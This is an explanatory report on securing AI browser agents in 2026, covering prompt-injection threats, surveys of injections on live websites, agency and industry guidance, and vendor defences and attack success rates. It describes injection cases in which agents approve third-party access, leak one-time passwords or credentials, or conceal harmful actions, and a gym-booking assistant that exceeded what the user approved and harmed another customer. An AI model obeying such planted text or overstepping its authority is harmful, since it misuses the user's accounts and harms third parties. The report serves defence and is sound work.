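# Securing AI browser agents: recommended practices as of 2026 and how they fit together

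## What is a browser agent, and why is it hard to secure?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task its user describes in ordinary language. People use browser agents to compare prices, book travel, fill in forms and move figures between web applications. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome. Developers can also build their own with Browser Use, an open-source framework.

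Most tasks worth delegating require a login, so the agent usually works in accounts the user has already signed in to. It also has to read pages that strangers can write on, and its language model cannot reliably tell their instructions from the user's. Most of the security problem comes from this combination.

### The agent loop

The model interacts with websites only through the harness, the ordinary software that gives it pages and carries out or refuses the actions it proposes. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as working in an observe-then-act loop.

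The harness first converts the current page into input for the model, either a screenshot or a text outline. The outline is commonly an accessibility snapshot, a list of the page's headings, links, buttons and fields like the one browsers prepare for screen readers, with an identifier for each element. The model receives this input along with its standing instructions, the user's task and the record of earlier steps. It then outputs a proposed action, such as clicking the button with a given identifier or typing a date into a field. A model that works from screenshots specifies a point on the screen instead of an identifier. The harness performs the action in the browser, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the model reports the task complete or requires input from the user.

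A browser agent can act as the user because it shares the user's signed-in session. When a person signs in, the website gives the browser a cookie or token, which the browser attaches to later requests to that site. The site treats any request carrying it as that person's, whether the person or the agent clicked the button. An agent in a signed-in browser can therefore read the user's mail, spend from a saved card or change account settings without having the password.

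The harness could refuse a bad action, but it often has little information for identifying one. Zverev and colleagues point out that a browser tool is far more general than a tool for sending email, because the same click command may follow a link or delete an account. The effect depends on the element clicked and on page scripts and servers whose behaviour the harness cannot predict.

### Forms of browser agent

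Four arrangements are common, and they differ mainly in what the agent can reach before anyone has restricted it.

| Form | Examples | Sessions | Files | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the user's everyday browser | Comet, Dia, Gemini in Chrome | Every site where the user has signed in with that browser | Whatever the browser can open, download or upload, unless the vendor blocks it | Any page the user can visit, including a company's internal ones |
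| Extension added to an ordinary browser | Claude in Chrome | The same sessions as the browser it sits in | Downloads and uploads; other local files only if the user permits it | Sites that the user and the vendor allow |
| Browser hosted in the cloud | Manus | Only those that the user opens there or transfers to it | Files on the remote machine, including any the user uploads | The public web; internal sites only through a special connection |
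| Developer framework | Browser Use, Skyvern | Those in the browser profile that the developer supplies | Whatever the developer's file tools cover | Whatever the machine's network reaches |

These limits depend on how each form of agent is built, and vendors tighten them in different ways. Anthropic, for instance, blocks its extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks, according to *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). In the paper's tests of seven browsers, the agents varied widely in which tabs and embedded frames they reached.

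A hosted browser runs on a remote machine, so it starts with the least access to the user's accounts. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents by their technical traits, found that Manus consistently reported the same Linux system, as one would expect from a pool of near-identical remote machines. Such a machine has none of the user's cookies at first, but once the user signs in to a site there, the remote session is as useful to an attacker as a local one.

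Agents built with a framework vary most in what they can access, because the developer decides everything. The test agent in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) ran with a Chrome profile that kept its cookies, history and saved passwords between trials. One of the agent's tools decrypted the saved logins on demand, but its file tool worked only inside a sandbox. Another developer could give the same kind of agent an empty profile and no file tool.

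### How text on a page becomes an action in an account

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading the content of another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which for most purposes means one website. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's in another, the policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's page or its cookies.

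The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it does not stop a person from copying data from one tab to another. A browser agent can move data the same way, by reading on one origin and typing on another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found agents carrying data across origins in violation of the policy, both in ordinary use and under attack.

An attacker exploits this through prompt injection, which means placing text in content the agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. The term also covers hostile text typed directly into a chatbot, but here it means only the indirect kind, which arrives through pages and messages. The harness gives the model the user's task and the page's text in a single stream, with nothing that reliably marks which words the model should obey. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) observes that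 training makes models harder to fool, but some attacks still succeed.

Besides the separation of origins, Iqbal lists two web protections that agents undo. Sites filter executable code out of what visitors post, but an injected instruction is plain prose and passes the filter. Browsers also rely on a person watching, and there may be nobody watching when an agent controls the browser. They require a real click before a page can open a pop-up, ask the user before it can use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window.

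Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds one party's authority and another party leads it to misuse that authority. Norm Hardy's original example was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers name the output file. A caller with no right to change the billing file could overwrite it by giving its name. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies this example to browser agents. A browser agent acts with the authority of the session, and the content of the page determines how it uses that authority.

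Hossen built a test site to see how easily a web page could lead agents to act against the user's wishes. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on that page described an access request as a pending step in the workflow. The agents followed the link and approved a third party's access to the account. In the other, the user asked the agents to finish pending setup work, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. This figure is a poor guide to today's products, because the test server required no login or second confirmation and stronger models have since overtaken the two tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The test does show that an injection need not look like an attack, since the note in the first scenario never told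 the model to disregard its task.

### Where an attacker can write

Zverev and colleagues give the attacker three positions.

The simplest case is a website the attacker runs, such as a phishing site, which an agent may reach through a search result or a link. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted sites prevents much of this, provided the agent can do its task using only those sites.

An attacker can also post hostile text on a site the user trusts, in a review, comment, support ticket or message, like any other visitor. A list of permitted sites doesn't block this text because it comes from a permitted origin. For example, a shop's prices and a stranger's review arrive from the same address, and only the shop's operator knows for certain which text the shop wrote.

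A page may also contain a third-party frame, a region whose content another company supplies, such as an advertisement. The browser records the frame's different origin and keeps its scripts away from the surrounding page. But when the harness combines the page into one text or image, the model may see the advertisement beside the site's checkout button with no reliable sign of who wrote either.

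Most web pages include outside content of this sort. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites. Third-party scripts write much of this content directly into the host page rather than into a separate frame. Iqbal traced who created the elements on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. A harness that relied on those records would fail to identify those elements as third-party.

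### The lethal trifecta and the invoice task

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Anyone who can add text to the untrusted content can then try to make the agent send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

An ordinary browser agent has all three parts of the trifecta without any special configuration. Its signed-in sessions expose private data, and the web supplies untrusted content. The agent can send data out by submitting forms or posting messages. Opening a web address also sends data to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain the data, so an agent barred from filling in forms may still leak. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades agents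 on seven scales of flexibility, three of which (trust in inputs, sensitivity of access, and power to act) largely overlap with the trifecta. A general-purpose browser agent belongs at or near the most flexible end of each.

The combination has already worked against a commercial product. Hossen recounts a published demonstration in which a user asked a browser's agent only to summarize a public page. A comment on that page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's signed-in mailbox and post it as a reply.

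A bookkeeper might have an agent fetch invoices from two supplier portals and enter the totals in the company's accounting web application, a job we will call the invoice task. The bookkeeper is signed in to all three sites. On one portal, each invoice has a message field meant for delivery queries, where people outside both companies can write.

This example contains the whole trifecta, even though the agent never has to visit a suspicious website. The private data include the invoices and everything the bookkeeper's account can see in the accounting application. The message field holds untrusted content on a trusted site. The agent can send data out by typing a reply into that field or through any address it can open. Strict separation of origins would not protect the bookkeeper, because the agent's job is to move figures from the portals to the accounting application.

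Attackers can also do harm without stealing data. Zverev and colleagues separate attacks on confidentiality, which leak data, from attacks on integrity, which cause actions the user did not want. An agent that passes the trifecta test can still be vulnerable to integrity attacks. An outsider who wants the agent to enter a false total, or to replace a supplier's bank details so that it pays the wrong person, doesn't need a way to send data out, because the change happens inside the accounting application, under the bookkeeper's name.

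### What surveys of live websites have found

Laboratory demonstrations leave open whether anyone plants such text on real pages. Several groups went looking in 2026.

In April, Google's security team reported that it had searched Common Crawl for known injection phrases. Common Crawl is a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2–3 billion web pages. Most raw matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the team had a Gemini model classify the intent of each match and judge whether the text was out of place, then reviewed the results by hand. The remaining injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI crawlers away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, but they were unsophisticated. Others contained commands to delete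 files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the category could have started with a few dozen pages or with thousands.

In an academic survey of the same archive, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot (some 1.2 billion addresses) for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two services that scan internet-facing servers raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

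Most of these injections appear to be site owners' attempts to deter or detect AI crawlers. Of the total, 4,093 aimed to protect content or personal information from reuse and 3,096 to expose bots, while only 13 tried to extract data. Site operators had placed four fifths of the Common Crawl cases. Comments and other posts by visitors, the position that matters in the invoice task, accounted for 220 cases, or 1.8%. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical lines that precede a page and that an agent working from a screenshot or an accessibility snapshot would not normally receive. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise a sample of the pages, the models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials, though none of the models had access to an account they could misuse.

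*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more worrying picture from a different kind of sample, the company's own telemetry. It also describes individual cases, including a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Four of twelve other cases were attempts to make an agent spend its user's money, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Across the telemetry, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

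Unit 42 did not publish the number of pages behind these percentages, and it knew of no confirmed successful attack on a deployed advertisement checker. Visible plain text was the delivery method in 37.8% of its detections, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of those in their academic sample as invisible to a human reader. Neither sample represents the pages that agents visit, so a defence that assumes hostile text is hidden would be unwise.

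Attackers have continued trying to reach users' money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The evidence so far suggests there have been many crude attempts, a few with criminal aims, but it includes very little proof that any succeeded. The evidence is weakest for the pages where browser agents are most exposed. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, partly because a site can show hostile text only to agents. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, so neither archive survey would include a message planted beside an invoice on a supplier's portal.

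## Who has issued recommendations, and what do they say?

Government security agencies, standards bodies and AI companies have published advice on securing AI agents, none of it binding. Most of it covers agents in general, including those that write code or answer customers without opening a web page, so readers have to work out how it applies to browser agents. The advice specific to browser agents comes mainly from university researchers, the research firm Gartner and security companies, and much of it concerns whether to use these agents at all.

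### Guidance from security agencies and industry

The guidance with the most official backing is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued on 1 May 2026 with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build or run agents, not for someone choosing a browser extension.

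The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes. Much of their advice is familiar, including giving agents little power, layering several defences and monitoring what agents do. One of their scenarios resembles the invoice task. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

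The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026 and called it preliminary. The brief divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, suppliers of tools and harnesses, the websites that agents visit, and users. Much of it describes what some developers already do, so it is less demanding than the agencies' lists. But it takes a clear position on prompt injection: security should not rely solely on detecting attacks, and deterministic limits outside the model's reasoning remain valuable because manipulated text cannot override them.

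OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a catalogue of risks, on 9 December 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work on generative AI for threat modelling, in which a team works out, before deploying a system, how an attacker might misuse it. They also warn that an earlier OWASP list, for applications that use language models, may miss attacks specific to agents.

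### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), these often influence what buyers demand of suppliers and what regulators expect of the companies they supervise. But NIST has so far produced more questions and plans than standards on agents.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agent identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses and said a project to demonstrate agent identification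 was planned. But the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comment on whether a demonstration would be the best approach.

A separate request for information, on agent security, drew over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, found that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters thought that established security practices still apply but need adapting, and they wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation.

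NIST's control overlays would come closest to meeting that request. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will include one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, but the project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft of either. The project covers the same systems as before, but its title now follows an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

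NIST's most useful publication for browser agents since the spring is *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August. It criticises several shortcuts people take to get agents working quickly, including giving an agent the user's password and running it under the user's own computer account. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series in October. In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These practices address a different problem from securing a browser.

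On 9 November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

### What the guidance asks for

The agencies, the forum and NIST agree on the general direction, but they cover different ground.

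| Subject | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Frontier Model Forum | NIST, August blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Separate identity and keys for each agent; credentials that expire with the job | Notes a "logged out" mode without user credentials; agent identity still an open question | No sharing of user credentials; short-lived, narrow tokens |
| Sites | Silent on websites; approved list of tools; approval for outbound network traffic | Limits on outbound traffic; no automatic opening of addresses that are not publicly indexed | Silent |
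| Privileges | The minimum for the task; agents cannot change their own privileges | Only what is strictly necessary, weighed against usefulness | Narrow permissions; no use of the user's local account |
| Content separation | Ranking of instructions by source; injection filters; separate agents for separate functions | Marking of outside text; tracking of where data came from; for riskier uses, no agent with the whole lethal trifecta | Silent |
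| Approvals | Before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide which | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions; warns of users clicking through | Sparing use, to avoid consent fatigue |
| Isolation | Segmentation; high-risk agents in separate domains | Sandbox; limited access to files | Hardened harness or sandbox for local agents |
| Logging | Tool calls, reasoning, decisions and privilege changes; agents cannot write to logs | Audit logs where appropriate; monitoring that protects privacy still an open question | Silent on what to record; warns of credentials left in logs |

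The row on sites contains the least advice, though the choice of websites matters more to a browser agent than to most other agents. The agencies' closest recommendation is to restrict an agent to an approved list of tools. That would considerably limit a coding agent, which might have a dozen tools, each with a narrow purpose. But a browser agent may have only one important tool, the browser, and approving it gives the agent access to every site the browser can reach. To limit a browser agent similarly, a company would have to list approved websites, and perhaps what the agent may do on each.

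The forum comes closer because one practice it describes stops an agent from automatically fetching an address that isn't already publicly indexed. This counters the leak through web addresses described earlier, since an address that an attacker invents to carry stolen data will not be in a public index.

Advice on identity is harder to apply. The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and to prove its identity whenever it calls a service. That works between systems that one company controls. But a supplier's portal has a login page made for people, and it will record whatever the agent does in the bookkeeper's session as the bookkeeper's own work. NIST warns about this loss of accountability. It acknowledges that the problem is harder for consumer services, which have little control over the agents that visit them and may be unable to tell them from people. The FIDO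 Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

Some of the advice is impractical if taken literally. The agencies give "network egress" (traffic leaving the organisation's network) as an example of an action that should wait for a person's approval. This would be rare for an agent confined to internal systems, but a browser agent sends a request to an outside server every time it opens a public web page, and nobody would approve each one. A sensible reading is that the agent should need approval to send company data somewhere new.

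### Block, limit or permit?

Gartner, whose reports many corporate security departments follow, advised in December 2025 that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the analysts' reasons. Default settings favour convenience over security, and a hostile page can take over the agent or trick it into giving up credentials. The agent may also make expensive mistakes on its own, such as booking the wrong flight. The analysts also worried that employees would have the agent complete their compulsory security training.

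Several of these problems would remain even if prompt injection were solved. Gartner's analysts also objected that, in normal operation, an AI browser's assistant sends page content, browsing history and open tabs to the vendor's servers. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* quotes Gartner as calling the resulting data loss "irreversible and untraceable". A company that accepts this reasoning would need assurances about how the vendor handles data as well as a better-defended agent.

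Gartner meant the block to last until companies could manage the risks adequately, though it thought companies with little tolerance for risk might need to keep it longer. It appears not to have revised the advice since.

Critics of the ban doubt it would work. Security Boulevard argues that employees already paste confidential documents into chatbots and get around blocks on software that makes them more productive. It adds that agents are now part of office products such as Microsoft 365 and Slack, which few companies could ban. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess the particular AI service behind each browser.

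The point about workarounds is plausible, and NIST similarly warns that people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure way is also easy. But neither critic offers figures on how many employees evade a ban, or on whether those who do take greater risks than they would have with permission. Security Boulevard's other argument, that the same risks exist in every agent, is less convincing. An agent inside a messaging product works mostly with that product's data, whereas a browser agent can start with access to every account the user has signed in to and read anything on the public web. Blocking the browser agent would therefore remove an unusually exposed agent, even though others would remain. Security Boulevard recommends buying specialised security tools instead, and names several.

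Vendors also favour using agents with safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum emphasises that the damage from an attack depends on what the agent can reach. An injection that does little to a tightly sandboxed agent could expose data if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, so the forum leaves deployers to decide the balance. It expects some skilled and risk-tolerant users to be better placed to use agents for sensitive work. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) acknowledges Gartner's advice and presents the company's own browser as a way to run agents under corporate controls. Both organisations have a commercial interest in what they recommend, and the forum's brief contains no measurements of how much its safeguards reduce harm.

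The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a middle position. They say organisations may use agents, but only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, because they consider security practices, standards and testing methods still immature. Until those improve, they advise organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to give up some efficiency to keep mistakes small and reversible. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. In the invoice task, for example, the company could first ask whether its suppliers can send invoices in a format the accounting application imports directly.

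The limit is imprecise. The agencies do not define a low-risk task, although they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. The document also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval and credentials issued only when needed. These controls would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such actions. On a strict reading, the invoice task falls outside the limit because it involves financial records and an application where a changed bank detail could misdirect a payment. A version in which the agent only downloads invoices and a person enters the totals would be easier to defend as low-risk.

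In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended this advice to individuals, after ABC News reported on a user who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant was pursuing the user's request by means the user had not approved, and no attack was involved. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly when it deals with outside services or may affect other people.

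Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the most specific advice for people choosing among products. They recommend caution with all agentic browsers because developers have not yet worked out how to secure them. They caution particularly against Claude in Chrome, which can insert its own code into web pages because it is an extension. They also consider ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Gemini in Chrome riskier. They found stronger security in Brave, Edge and Firefox, whose agents could do less. The tests date from January and February 2026, so the ranking may no longer hold.

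The ranking will probably go out of date before the reasoning behind it does. The safer products gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the riskier ones let the agent use the browser much as a person would. With that kind of access, the separation between websites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated cross-site data theft on Atlas and reported it to OpenAI, which declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack. In effect, OpenAI treated the model's ability to ignore hostile text as part of the defence.

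## Can the model be relied on to ignore hostile text on a page?

The best models now ignore most hostile text in tests, but no developer has shown that a model will ignore all of it. Developers try to reduce the risk by training the model to rank the user's instructions above anything on a page, marking outside text before the model reads it, scanning pages for injections, and having a second model vet each action. These controls are all probabilistic, meaning that they depend on a model's judgement and so sometimes fail.

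### Training the model and marking outside text

Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it tasks in which a page or email contains an instruction the user never gave, and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. The model should learn to obey its developer and its user and to treat page text as information. Google trains Gemini on known attacks, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025).

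An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, however, because some are needed for the task. A supplier's portal, for example, may tell visitors to choose a billing period before they can download an invoice. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and Hossen's test note got past that judgement because it was written to look like a pending step in the work. Vague requests make the judgement harder. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises against telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because almost any instruction in the inbox could then seem relevant.

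Marking outside text is often called spotlighting. The harness puts markers around the page's text, or alters the text in some consistent way, and tells the model that anything marked like this is data. Parker lists spotlighting among Gemini's protections, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses it too. The marks show the model where text came from but don't force it to treat that text as data. Since the harness often can't identify who wrote each part of a page, the supplier's total and a stranger's message in the invoice task would probably carry the same mark.

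Training and marking are both aimed at hostile instructions, so they do little against false information. If a message beside an invoice gives a false "corrected" total, the agent could enter that figure while following only the bookkeeper's instructions.

### Scanning pages and vetting actions

Chrome uses a separate model, called a classifier, to check every page its agent sees for deliberate attempts to misdirect the agent. It runs while the main model plans its next step. If the classifier detects such an attempt, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag every attempt.

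Anthropic runs similar detectors, which it calls probes, on the content its agents receive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that the probes help some models much more than others. In one test of coding agents, they reduced the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic checks the agent's proposed actions instead of the content it has read. The main model, or planner, reads the page and proposes an action. Before Chrome carries it out, the critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's stated goal. If the critic approves, Chrome performs the action. If the critic vetoes it, the planner receives feedback and tries to make a better plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

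Google keeps unfiltered page content away from the critic so that hostile text cannot reach it directly. The idea comes partly from research designs that hide untrusted content from the model in charge. Without seeing the page, the critic can still recognize that a bank transfer has nothing to do with fetching invoices. But the bookkeeper did ask the agent to enter the total in the accounting application, and a critic that has not seen the invoice cannot detect that the total is false. An attacker might also reach the critic indirectly. Parker does not specify what the metadata contain. If they include a message or web address that the planner wrote, a misled planner could pass on the attacker's words.

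Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, combines its probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, including actions in the browser. An attack has to get past both, which helps most when the two fail on different attacks. Google has not published success rates with and without its critic, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helps.

### How vendors search for new attacks

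OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and can repeat this several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions that succeed, so the attacker gets better at writing them. It also has an advantage over criminals because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show outsiders.

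The method found attacks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records to look for weaknesses in its monitoring and other safeguards.

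Google's automated system starts with attacks that security researchers wrote, uses language models to expand on them, and generates hostile websites in a sandbox. Google prioritises attacks delivered through social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many people, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as unauthorised payments or stolen credentials. Engineers use the attacks' success rate to check whether a change to Chrome has weakened its defences, and they can distribute a fix quickly through automatic updates.

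Neither company's account includes success rates. A model that resists one attacker well can still be vulnerable to a better one. Anthropic's coding tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Both figures are for the model without probes.

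### Attack success rates in 2026

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could adapt to the model. Anthropic's September system card reports both. In the table, "safeguards" means auto mode for browser use and only probes for the other tests. "Computer use" means operating a desktop through its screen, as a person would.

| Test and model | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
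|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No; attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% |
| Browser use, Opus 5 | As above | No | 2.09% (7 scenarios) | 0% |
| Browser use, Sonnet 5 | As above | No | 0.28% (2 scenarios) | 0% |
| Browser use, Fable 5 | As above | No | 6.04% (18 scenarios) | 0.09% (1 scenario) |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Partly; trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
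| Coding, Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly; trained on the same scenarios | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |

The browser results are encouraging. The model was certain to encounter the attack in every scenario, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, where probes are always on, so customers never use the unprotected version. Anthropic also checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

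But the testers developed the attacks against an older model and replayed them, so the results give little evidence of how the current model would handle an attacker who studies it. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give false confidence. It also considers its coding test harsher than real conditions, since real attackers do not know the exact deployment they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt.

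The model a customer selects may not be the one that reads the page. When a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. All the successful attacks in the harsher coding test also came through the older model.

The results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers include. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios and suggested that Anthropic might have solved browser-based injection. Attacks succeeded against the same model in 7 of September's 110 scenarios when its safeguards were off. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in the earlier report and 4.8% in September, when the results covered nine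 more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

That benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, and it also compares models from different developers. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as more resistant than Opus 5, and a successor to Fable 5.1, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

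### What outside testers found

The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions. In the best documented one, Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST), and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Published counts of attempts range from over 240,000 to over 272,000, and more than 8,000 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, and Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that no model resisted every attack.

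An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final response met certain conditions, such as concealing that action. A bookkeeper who reads only the final response could therefore miss a successful attack.

Averages over all attempts also understate what the best attacks can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which 1.8 million attacks on 22 models produced over 60,000 successes, or about 3%. The organisers used the data to build a benchmark whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

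In June 2026, the company LayerX showed that the same attack worked on all six AI browsers and plugins it tested: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX's researchers built a page that presented the agents' task as a game in which the usual rules did not apply. The agents then copied login credentials, in this case a harmless test file, from the user's signed-in code repository and sent them to the attacker. None of the products flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

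LayerX sells browser security, so it benefits from alarming results. Mascellino reports no success rate or number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. The result is still hard to dismiss because the same idea worked on products from six companies. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three vendors did not respond.

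Another security vendor, PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including newer ones such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, covers office tasks outside the browser.

### How small rates accumulate

An attack success rate that looks negligible can become a serious risk over many exposures. If an attack has probability p of succeeding each time the model is exposed to hostile text, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is about 63%.

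The formula assumes that every exposure has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. In practice, repeating an injection often produces the same result. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on computer use without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth attempt and near certainty by the 200th. The measured figure at the 200th attempt was 78.6%.

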